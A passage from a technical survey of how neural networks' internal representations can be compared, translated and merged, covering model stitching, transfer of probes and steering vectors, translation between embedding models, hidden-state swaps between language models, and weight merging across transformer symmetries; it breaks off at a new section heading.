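Suppose the source model responds only to colour and the receiving model only to shape. For a picture of a zero on a red background, x′ may be red but contain no zero. The receiving model's response to x′ then gives no information about zeros, so the connecting layer learns the wrong mapping. If both models respond to shape, x′ has to preserve the features the source model uses to recognise a zero, so the receiving model should respond to x′ much as it does to the original picture.

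To test this, the researchers trained a source model on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class, and a receiving model on normal images. The two scored as very similar at later layers under both ordinary stitching and direct matching, so direct matching doesn't solve the problem by itself. With the new method, similarity fell to chance. It fell less for a source model trained without labels, and even less for one that differed only in its random start.

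They also compared ordinary image classifiers with robust ones, which are trained on images altered to mislead them. Earlier stitching experiments had found the two kinds compatible, but the new method showed clear differences. Pairs of robust networks were more similar than any other pairing.

The method works only if the connecting layer learns from the receiving model. Training the layer on the correct labels instead brought back the earlier problem, because the labels don't depend on how the receiving model processes x′.

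Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check their results against, and they studied only image classifiers. The test may also be too strict for questions about transfer. Two networks might respond differently to the artificial images, which can be very unlike photographs, but agree on every input they would receive in practice. A low score is a reason to doubt that the networks work alike, but one could still build a useful connection between them.

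### Stitching language models

Stitching by exploiting clusters is probably harder with language models than with image classifiers. An image classifier may have only ten possible answers, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and the right choice depends on many details of the preceding text.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of models of different sizes from three families: EleutherAI's Pythia, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2. They used direct matching, so the connecting layers never trained on next-token prediction. For each pair, they fitted one affine map up from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger model's, and another map down. If a and b are the two models' activations for the same token, the training loss is

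‖Up(a) − b‖² + ‖Down(b) − a‖² + α( ‖Down(Up(a)) − a‖² + ‖Up(Down(b)) − b‖² ),

apart from averaging over coordinates. The terms multiplied by α encourage each map to undo the other. The team mostly joined the models around their middle layers, but the Gemma models about three-quarters of the way through.

The table gives each model's loss on web text, where lower is better. The percentages compare a stitched network with the model that supplied its later layers.

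| Smaller and larger model | Their own losses | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 and 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 and 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 and 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to the original models' and attribute the gap mainly to the weaker model in each pair. This fits GPT-2, where feeding the small model into the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's own loss. But feeding Gemma 2B into Gemma 9B gives a network that is clearly worse than either. Loss is a logarithm, so a 39% increase in loss corresponds to a larger change in probability. If the logarithm is the usual natural one, Gemma 9B gives the correct token about 2.5 times as much probability as the stitched network does, on a geometric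 average. For the opposite direction, the factor is only about 1.2.

The smaller model's narrower residual stream seems to be a secondary problem. Mapping Gemma 9B's activations down into the 2B model's space and back up raised the loss by only 13%, so most of what the larger model's later layers need can fit in the narrower space. The rest of the 39% probably comes from information that the smaller model either hasn't computed by that layer or doesn't store in a form that an affine map can recover.

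No stitched network beat the smaller model in its pair, even when the early layers came from the larger one. This contrasts with Bansal and colleagues' results for image networks, but the training methods also differ. The goal of direct matching is to reproduce what the receiving model would have computed, so the training doesn't favor improving on it.

### Moving sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

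Chen and colleagues also used the maps to move research tools between models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers train sparse autoencoders because the features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes

features = σ(hW_e + b_e), reconstruction = features · W_d + b_d,

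where σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most features at zero.

To use a small model's autoencoder on a larger model, one can map the larger model's activations down, apply the autoencoder, and map the result back up. Because both maps are affine, one can merge them into the autoencoder's weights. If the map down multiplies by P↓ and the map up by P↑, the encoder matrix W_e becomes P↓W_e and the decoder matrix W_d becomes W_dP↑, and the constant terms change accordingly.

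The transferred autoencoder was better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. One reason is that it can detect only features within a subspace that has no more dimensions than the smaller model's residual stream. It was more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, an autoencoder trained from it explained about 90% of the variance in the activations with 30 to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even after including the computation used to fit the maps. This saving depends on already having an autoencoder for the smaller model, and for small autoencoders, fitting the maps takes more computation than it saves.

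Probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, transferred well. On average over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on the 160M model's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on the 160M model.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, had mixed results when transferred between the two Gemma models. To make a model answer in another language, the team used a vector equal to the average difference between activations for English text and for its translation into that language. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

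Chen and colleagues also tested which features the maps preserve in GPT-2. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in all versions of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features, such as one that marks the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use much of their extra space for features with increasingly specific meanings, which would have no counterpart in the smaller model.

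Although these models were trained separately, those within each family share a developer, a general design, training data and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The shared tokenizer gives every activation in one model an exact counterpart in the other, and researchers fit the maps to those pairs. Models from different families often divide the same sentence into different tokens, so researchers have to decide which activations correspond before they can fit a map.

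## Translating internal vectors from one model to another

Embedding models avoid the tokenizer problem because they turn a whole sentence or passage into a single vector. Search tools use these vectors to find documents similar in meaning to a query. Any two embedding models can process the same text, so it's easy to see which vectors correspond, but the vectors are still in different coordinates.

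### Relative representations

One solution is to describe each text by how similar it is to certain other texts. Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and called the result a relative representation. They choose a set of items, called anchors, and run both models on them. In the notation of Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, the relative representation of an item z is

r(z) = [ sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(a_k)) ],

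where E is the embedding model, a₁ to a_k are the anchors, and sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Suppose one model has two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a text at (0.6, 0.8). The text's relative representation, its cosine similarity to each anchor, is also (0.6, 0.8). If another model has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the text is at (−0.8, 0.6), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. If the other model instead stretches the first coordinate tenfold, the cosines become 0.99 and 0.13. Relative representations therefore match only when the angles between the text and the anchors are the same in both models.

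Moschella and colleagues used this method to stitch networks together without training a connecting layer. But the method requires running both models on the anchors, so someone who has only a file of vectors from an unknown model can't use it.

### Translation without paired examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers this harder case. In its scenario, an attacker has stolen a database of vectors but has neither the documents nor the model that produced them. The attacker knows roughly what kind of text the documents contain and can run a different embedding model. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate between the two models' spaces even though the two sets of vectors come from entirely different texts.

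For each space, vec2vec has an input adapter (A₁ or A₂), which maps vectors into a shared space, and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂), which maps them out again. A network T between the adapters serves both spaces. The translation from the first space to the second is

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))),

and F₂ is the translation in the opposite direction. All these parts are small nonlinear networks.

With no pairs, the training can't compare a translation with the right answer, so it relies on four indirect requirements:

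- Translated vectors should look like genuine ones. Separate networks learn to tell them apart, and vec2vec learns to fool those networks. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own should return unchanged.
- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back, F₂(F₁(x)), should also return unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.

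The first requirement isn't enough by itself, because a translator could meet it while turning every recipe into a realistic vector for a football report. For one pair of models, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly. That figure fell to zero when the team removed any one of the third requirement, the fourth requirement, or the contest in the shared space.

Jha and colleagues trained translators for all 20 ordered pairs of five embedding models, using Wikipedia passages and questions people asked online. To test a translation, they found the target model's vector closest to it among 8,192 candidates (800 for tweets) and checked whether that vector came from the same text. Three of the five models are built on the same pretrained model, BERT, and the table separates the pairs accordingly.

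| Share of texts matched correctly | Pairs with different pretrained models | Pairs that both use BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based text | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| The same, with no translation | 0% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% | 46–100% |

The BERT pairs did not need a translator on Wikipedia-based text, probably because fine-tuning had left their coordinates mostly unchanged. The evidence about unrelated models therefore comes from the other 14 pairs. Their results on Wikipedia text and tweets are impressive, but most matched fewer than 30% of medical records. Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time.

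The paper also reports cosine similarities of up to 0.92 between translated and true vectors, but these are less informative because some embedding models give all texts fairly similar vectors, so even a wrong translation can score high. For one pair of models, vec2vec scored 0.87, while a baseline that matched no texts correctly scored 0.85.

Translated vectors can still reveal private information. Jha and colleagues applied an existing tool for reconstructing text to translated vectors from 50 corporate emails. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, such as names, dates and lunch orders. An attacker needs a fairly large database of stolen vectors. In one test, 50,000 vectors gave 81% correct matches, but 10,000 gave only 1%.

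### A linear map is enough

Dar's mini-vec2vec does the same job without the adversarial training. It starts by sorting each model's vectors into 20 clusters. If S^A and S^B are the tables of cosine similarities between the cluster centres in the two models, it looks for the matching π that maximises

Σᵢⱼ S^A_ij · S^B_π(i)π(j).

This works because clusters can be recognised by their distances from one another. If cookery is close to farming and far from law in one model, the other model probably has three clusters in much the same arrangement.

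Mini-vec2vec then uses the matched centres as anchors for relative representations, repeating the clustering 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matches. It pairs each vector in the first space with the average of the 50 vectors in the second space that have the most similar relative representations. It then fits a rotation to these approximate pairs, uses the rotation to find better pairs, and repeats these steps many times to produce a linear map.

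On the same 20 pairs of models, this map matched 96–100% of the Wikipedia-based texts. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor, and it needed 60,000 texts instead of two million. The nonlinear networks in vec2vec were evidently unnecessary for this task. A stolen database of vectors is also easier to exploit than it seemed from the vec2vec results.

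The spaces are still not exact rotations of each other. Dar subtracted each space's average vector before measuring cosines, which removes the inflation described above. The average cosine between translated and true vectors then ranged from 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the pair. At a cosine of 0.5, the translated vector accounts for only a quarter of the true vector's squared length, even when scaled to fit best. That is enough to pick one text out of 8,192, but a later computation might depend on the part the translation misses.

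### "Plato's Key": swapping one hidden state

Unlike an embedding model's output vector, a language model's internal vector is a step in a longer computation, so a translation is useful only if the receiving model's later layers can continue from it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Plato’s Key*.

When a language model completes "The capital of France is", its early and middle layers build a vector at the last token of "France". Later layers use that vector to look up the answer in the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues call the vector the key and the answer, "Paris", the value. They translate only the key, so the receiving model has to look up the value in its own weights.

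To fit the translation, they run both models on the same facts and record the keys at one layer of each. They subtract the mean keys, μ_A for the source model and μ_B for the receiving model, and put the results in the columns of two matrices, Z_A and Z_B. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, gives

Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and then R = UVᵀ.

This R is the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Of all possible rotations (including reflections), it brings the source model's keys closest to the receiving model's. If the models have different widths, R also drops or adds dimensions. The translation of a new key z_A is

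ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A), with s = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖.

The single number s gives the translated keys about the same overall spread as the receiving model's own keys. Computing R and s requires no gradual training, and neither model's weights change.

Suppose the receiving model is completing "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally continue with "Berlin". The researchers replace its key for "Germany" with a translated version of the source model's key for "France". If the receiving model now answers "Paris", the transfer has succeeded.

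Cheng and colleagues tried this on 20 ordered pairs drawn from 12 base models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters. Their 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair they used only facts that both models could recall. They fitted each translation on one group of fewer than 5,000 facts, used a second group to choose the layers, and tested on a third. No subject appeared in more than one group, so a translation tested on facts about France had not been fitted on any.

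The translated key produced the source model's answer 41% of the time for the median pair, with a range of 34% to 46%. Random rotations, and rotations fitted to shuffled facts, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. Swapping in the receiving model's own key for "France" succeeded a median of 55% of the time. The swap therefore fails almost half the time even without translation, so the 41% should be compared with 55% rather than 100%.

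### Why the scale matters

More flexible maps mostly did no better:

| Map | Pairs where it beat the rotation | No significant difference | Pairs where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map (ridge regression) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| The same, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Rescaling the linear map made it about as good as the rotation, so a large part of its disadvantage was the length of its vectors. The rotation's advantage therefore doesn't establish that models differ only by a rotation.

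The last row has the same problem. The least-squares scale, which minimises the total squared error, is tr(Σ) / ‖Z_A‖². This can't exceed ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖, and equals it only when the rotated keys match the receiving model's keys perfectly, apart from length. When the match is imperfect, least squares makes every translated key shorter, which moves it towards the average key. That lowers the error but gives the later layers a weaker signal of which country to look up. The translation with the smallest error is therefore not always the most useful one, as Csiszárik and colleagues also found with stitching.

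### Chains, compression and failed recalls

Rotations also work in sequence. Translating a key from model A to model B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of translating directly from A to C. Large, unrelated errors in the two rotations would probably have caused a bigger loss. In principle, researchers could translate between any two of 12 models by fitting 11 rotations, each linking one hub model to another model and used in both directions, instead of 66 rotations for all pairs. A rotation that used only 256 principal components per model, a small part of the full space, kept a median of 74% of the accuracy.

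A translated key from another model recovered 18% of the facts that the receiving model had stored but failed to recall when prompted. Control methods recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the receiving model had the fact in its weights but had built a poor key for finding it. Other research makes this plausible. Models that learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A", but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that they can recognise the reversed answer when they see it.

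This explanation assumes that the key contains only an address. If the source model's vector for "France" already includes information about Paris, part of the 18% could be knowledge from the source model.

Apart from that possibility, nothing in the experiment gives the receiving model a fact it lacks. The main test uses only facts both models know, and the receiving model supplies the answer from its own weights. The translation carries over a way of referring to France, which would be useful for communication between models but is much less than a transfer of knowledge.

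The experiment also replaces only one vector, at one token and one layer, in very short prompts. It tested no model above 27 billion parameters. It also requires access to hidden states, which companies don't normally give users of closed models.

Trask based the idea of transplanting neurons on this experiment, but Cheng and colleagues moved whole hidden states. A general rotation mixes all the coordinates, so one neuron in the source model usually corresponds to a combination of many in the target model.

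### Steering with the vector for a word

Cheng and colleagues replaced a hidden state outright. Steering instead adds a vector to it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested whether steering vectors for single words can move between models. For each word t, it computes

v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t,

where u_t is the vector that the model uses to score the word t at its output. J_ℓ is the average derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to those at layer ℓ, so v_t is the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the score of t.

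For 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, the researchers fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They judged a translated vector by its side effects on the probabilities of other words. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Across 2,499 of these other words, the side effects of the translated vector and the receiving model's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones. Rotations fitted to shuffled words gave no positive correlation.

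The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of its score. That percentage compares the patterns of side effects from the two translation methods, not the strength of the translated and native vectors. Some of the agreement also comes from the output vectors. A linear map fitted to those alone, without the layers in between, reached 0.68.

The same kind of rotation can map a word's vector from a language model into a model that processes images. The researchers took vectors from language models such as Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant". They then used a rotation to map the result into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added it to one half of an image of two dogs, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half only. This worked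 92% of the time across 24 pairs of objects and four language models.

Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which may have brought its two kinds of representation together. A harder test used 19 image classifiers that were never trained on text. A translated vector raised the score of the intended class in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, but on average it had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and the figure was 20% in the opposite direction. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was the general category. This fits Koepke and colleagues' evidence that vision and language models agree better on categories than on details.

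The researchers also consider why a rotation works so well. Theorems such as that of Roeder and colleagues guarantee at most an invertible linear map, which could stretch some directions. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each block, so stretching the stream would change what the model computes. This fixes the angles within a model but doesn't explain why two separately trained models end up with similar angles. When the researchers replaced the normalisation in a small image classifier, the rotation did no worse relative to the best linear map. They suggest that the Platonic hypothesis could explain the similar angles, but they did not test this.

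### Probes and steering vectors need different translations

A vector for a concept can serve either as a probe or as a steering vector. Suppose w is a probe for model A, and a linear map predicts A's activations from B's, so that h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b. Then

wᵀh_A ≈ (M_BAᵀ w)ᵀ h_B + constant.

The probe to use in model B is therefore M_BAᵀ w. Translating a steering vector δ requires the map from A to B instead, because adding δ in model A corresponds to adding M_AB δ in model B. If the map is a rotation, both rules translate a given vector the same way, but with other maps they generally don't.

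Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They used three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on last-token activations from 12,800 neutral texts, so the maps had no special information about either concept. They compared steering vectors at strengths that caused equal disturbance on neutral text, because a vector could otherwise look effective just by disrupting the model more.

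Even within one model, the best probe and the best steering vector were different. The simplest steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations for true and false statements. When both disturbed the model equally, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21–64% of that vector's effect. A probe can use anything that correlates with the truth, including features that have little influence on what the model says.

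Probes translated from one model to another kept 81–91% of the native probe's above-chance performance. Translated steering vectors had 44–93% of the native vector's effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. This gap is less certain than it looks, because the native probes were nearly perfect, which compresses the differences between good probes. On a measure that corrects for this, translated probes kept 65–79% and outperformed the steering vectors in nine of 12 cases. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

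Errors in the maps may also weaken the translated vectors. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. So if a translated steering vector has a weak effect, the two models may represent truth differently, or the map may just be inaccurate in that part of the activation space.

*VERS* (2026) found something closer to the opposite within Alibaba's Qwen3 family. A steering vector from the 1.7-billion-parameter model made larger models, up to 235 billion parameters, express less doubt and write shorter reasoning. Reading the larger models was harder. A tool that describes the small model's activations in words and then rebuilds them from the description recovered 63% of the variance in the small model but only 33–39% in larger ones. This result is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's,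 because a probe needs only one number from the activations, while this tool tries to recover them in full.

### A result close to the baseline

Two results from 2025 were encouraging. Chen and colleagues had some success moving steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used a rotation to move steering vectors from a reference space into a Llama model. The moved vectors scored 5.6 points lower than native ones on the paper's measure of faithfulness.

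Ayushi Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) reports less favourable results. It translated concept vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models and counted how often steering had the intended effect. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), translated vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for native vectors, 67.3% for a single universal vector, and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the translated vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but the test had little power because it included only five models.

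Translated vectors are very unlikely to be better than native ones in general, so the order of these scores is probably noise. The more serious problem is that native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points. If steering barely works within a model on a test, we can't use that test to judge whether steering transfers between models. Agarwal also used the best steering strength for each pair, which can raise a score by chance. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against transfer.

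### What separates successes from failures

Whether two models are related matters most when vectors are transferred without a map between the models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained steering vectors to make a model better at mathematics, then added them unchanged to other versions of the model of the same size, such as its instruction-tuned or mathematical version. The vectors usually kept some of their benefit. Like the BERT embedding models, these versions descend from a shared base model.

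Once researchers fit a map, family seems to matter much less. In "Plato's Key", the median transfer accuracy is 43% for the nine pairs of models from the same family and 40% for the 11 pairs from different families. The most accurate pair, at 46%, transfers from China's GLM-4-9B to Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. As a share of the accuracy of the receiving model's own keys, the median is 75% for pairs from different families and 69% for pairs from the same family. The pairs share many models and use different facts, so neither difference means much, but a strong effect of family should have been visible.

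Cárdenas Piepereit concluded that the transfer of activation states depends on architecture, but this may be specific to the two small models in that study. The lowest score in "Plato's Key", 34%, came from translating Llama 3.1-8B's keys for Mistral-7B, which has a very similar architecture. Mistral also had the lowest score among models using their own keys (44%), so the 34% probably has more to do with Mistral than with the translation.

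None of the successful transfers between families fully tests whether maps work across different tokenizers. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of a name, and Sadeghi and Becker used the last token of a text. In both cases, the two models have processed the same words by that point. The *Jacobian-Space* experiments used only words that are a single token in all five families, which left 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words and excluded most rare names and technical terms. Translating a model's state partway through a long document would mean matching thousands of tokens that may not line up.

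How well a map works also depends on the content being translated and the data used to fit the map. Cheng and colleagues fitted and tested their rotations on the same kinds of facts. Vec2vec did well on text similar to its training data and much worse on medical records, and Sadeghi and Becker's maps fitted their concept texts worse than neutral ones. These failures could mean that models agree less about specialised subjects or that the maps had too few examples of them. Fitting a new map on medical text would help to tell these explanations apart, because it would still do poorly if the models agreed little about medicine.

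## Merging weights and moving fine-tuning updates

A translator between two models has to run again for every new input. Merging their weights would give a single network that needs no translator and takes no more compute to run than either original. The obvious way to merge networks of the same shape, averaging their weights position by position, can fail badly, as a very small example shows.

Network A takes a number x. One of its two hidden neurons computes relu(x), the other computes relu(−x), and the output is the difference:

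relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

Network B is network A with its two hidden neurons swapped, so it also returns x. Both the incoming and outgoing weights are (1, −1) in A and (−1, 1) in B. They average to (0, 0), so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's neurons back before averaging makes the merged network return x.

### Loss barriers

To measure this kind of failure, researchers follow the straight line from one network's weights to the other's and record how much the loss rises on the way. If θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights and L(θ) is the loss of a network with weights θ, the loss barrier is the largest value of

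L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

for any λ between 0 and 1. Two networks with a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity.

In the example, the network at position λ outputs (2λ − 1)²x. If the loss is squared error and the squared inputs average 1, both original networks have a loss of 0, but the network halfway between them has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Swapping B's neurons back lowers the barrier to 0.

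### Why related models are easier to merge

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, treats two kinds of merging separately: combining fine-tuned versions of one base model, and combining networks trained from different random weights. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are much easier to combine. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, review two well-known methods. "Model soups" average several fine-tuned versions of a model, which can make the result generalise better than its ingredients. "Task arithmetic" works with task vectors, defined as

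τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base.

Adding several task vectors to the base model can give it several skills at once, and subtracting one can remove a skill.

This works partly because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. *CERSA* compared fine-tuned and original versions of the image model ViT-Large, and found that the main directions of their weight matrices were more than 99.5% similar (*CERSA* (2026) uses this to make fine-tuning cheaper). For small changes, a network's output is also roughly linear in its weights:

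f(θ_base + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ_base) + ∇f · τ₁ + ∇f · τ₂.

Each update then has about the same effect as it would alone, although updates for different tasks can still conflict. The approximation requires all the models to be close to the same θ_base. Models trained from different random weights don't share a θ_base, and averaging their weights usually fails.

### Does reordering the neurons remove the barrier?

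Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barrier between separately trained networks is mostly due to the order of their neurons. If the networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's neurons should almost always bring the barrier close to zero.

Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). There are far too many orderings to try them all, so their weight-matching method looks for one that makes the two models' weights as close as possible. It could nearly remove the barrier between small image classifiers, but only when they were unusually wide. ResNet-20 needed 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 needed four times, according to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025).

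Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks can be averaged without reordering their neurons, although researchers had generally assumed that width helped by providing more orderings to choose from. Averaging two ResNet-20 networks at 32 times normal width produced a network 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, compared with 5.1 points after reordering them by weight matching. Randomly shuffling one network's neurons before averaging did little harm.

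A wider version of the opening example shows how this is possible. Each network has four hidden neurons, but A uses only the first two and B only the last two. The averaged network has both pairs, with every weight halved. Each pair contributes x/4, so the output is x/2, half the correct value. In a classifier, shrinking all the outputs equally changes the confidence but not which class scores highest. Ito and colleagues corrected the confidence by rescaling the outputs.

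Real networks don't divide their neurons so neatly, but very wide ones behave similarly. At layer ℓ, the merged network's activations are approximately

λ^ℓ a_A + (1 − λ)^ℓ a_B,

where a_A and a_B are the original networks' activations at that layer. This means that a low barrier does not show that two networks learned the same features in a different order. They may have learned different features that don't interfere with each other.

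### The symmetries of a transformer

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, because one can also rotate the residual stream or make matching changes to a head's queries and keys. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use these symmetries and several others:

- One can multiply the residual stream by any positive number, because normalisation removes the multiplier before each block reads the stream.
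- One can put a layer's attention heads in any order, because the layer adds up their outputs.
- Inside a head, one can replace the value weights W_V with W_V N, for any invertible matrix N, and the output weights W_O with N⁻¹W_O.
- In the gated MLPs of many recent models, one can rescale part of each neuron and undo the change in the next matrix.

Some architectures allow fewer of these changes. For example, a common way to encode word positions limits which changes can be made to queries and keys.

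### How Li and Shen align two transformers

The method requires two models with the same architecture and tokenizer. It first moves the learned parameters of the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weight matrices, so that the residual stream can be rotated freely.

Li and Shen next use a version of weight matching. They collect all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream and compute the rotation that brings one model's matrices closest to the other's. They then pair up the MLP neurons and the attention heads. To pair the heads, they compare two products that the changes inside a head don't affect: W_Q W_Kᵀ, from the query and key weights, and W_V W_O, from the value and output weights.

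Li and Shen then improve the alignment by gradient descent. At each step, they pick a random λ, blend the two models in that proportion and measure the blend's loss on a batch of data. They adjust the rotations, multipliers and within-head matrices to lower this loss, but keep the order of heads and neurons fixed. Every adjustment preserves the original models' outputs exactly. To keep each rotation valid, they write it as (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹, where S is a matrix equal to minus its own transpose, and train S.

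Earlier methods transformed one model to fit the other, while Li and Shen transform both. This does not allow any additional merged networks. If G_A and G_B are the rotations of the two models, then for any weight matrix that reads from the stream,

λG_AᵀW_A + (1 − λ)G_BᵀW_B = G_Aᵀ[λW_A + (1 − λ)RᵀW_B], with R = G_B G_Aᵀ.

The right-hand side applies the single rotation R to model B, then rotates the whole merged network, which doesn't affect its outputs. Transforming both models must therefore help by making good solutions easier to find. It lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

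### How much of the barrier remains

For two Pythia models with a billion parameters each, the barrier was 4.60 without alignment and 4.75 after weight matching. Training the transformations of both models lowered it to 0.23. Weight matching can fail because it compares weights without taking into account the merged network's performance, and small errors can build up over many layers.

A barrier of 4.60 multiplies perplexity by about 100, while one of 0.23 raises it by about 26%. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.)

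Alignment also helped image models, lowering the barrier between two ViT-L classifiers from 6.47 to 0.66. The original models were 83% and 86% accurate on ImageNet. Every aligned blend that Li and Shen tested scored at least 69%, whereas an unaligned average scored about 0.1%.

The results for larger language models vary considerably:

| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment | Perplexity of the originals | Worst perplexity between them |
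|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

OLMo-7B did much worse than Pythia-6.9B, although the models are about the same size and Li and Shen trained the transformations for the same number of steps. They suggest that training data, initialization or the course of training could explain the difference.

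The Pythia pairs may also be unusually easy to merge. The two models in each pair trained on the same text collection, with duplicates removed for one of them. Li and Shen do not report whether the models also started from the same random weights. If the models did, they are more closely related than "separately trained" suggests. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on two different datasets, so they are a better test of merging across data. Their barrier after alignment was about three times that of Pythia-6.9B.

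### A merged model that works may still have lost knowledge

A low barrier means that the merged network still predicts text well. It doesn't show that the network retains everything the two originals learned, because the barrier could be zero even if the network retained only what both had learned.

The barrier in this experiment probably also makes the merged networks look better than they are, because Li and Shen trained the Pythia-1B transformations on about 400 million tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on test articles from the same collection. A blend with only 10% of one Pythia-1B model had a perplexity of 13.0, well below that of either original.

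This is probably because the training adapted the blends to Wikipedia, which it could not do for the originals because the transformations preserve their outputs. The rotation of the residual stream alone has about two million adjustable numbers, which is ample capacity for this adaptation. The halfway network's loss is 0.54 higher than that better blend's, a gap more than twice the reported barrier.

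On other tests, the merged model did much worse than an original model. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the merged Pythia-1B scored 64.4%, compared with 83.9% for an original model and 35.5% for an unaligned average. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, it scored 56.4%, compared with 71.0% for the original and 50% for guessing. Alignment improved the PIQA score by only 2 points. Li and Shen attribute the losses partly to their small training budget and expect more data to help.

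Neither test measures whether the merged model kept knowledge that only one of the original models had. Such a test would require two models with different knowledge, and questions that only one of them could answer.

### Merging networks that know different things

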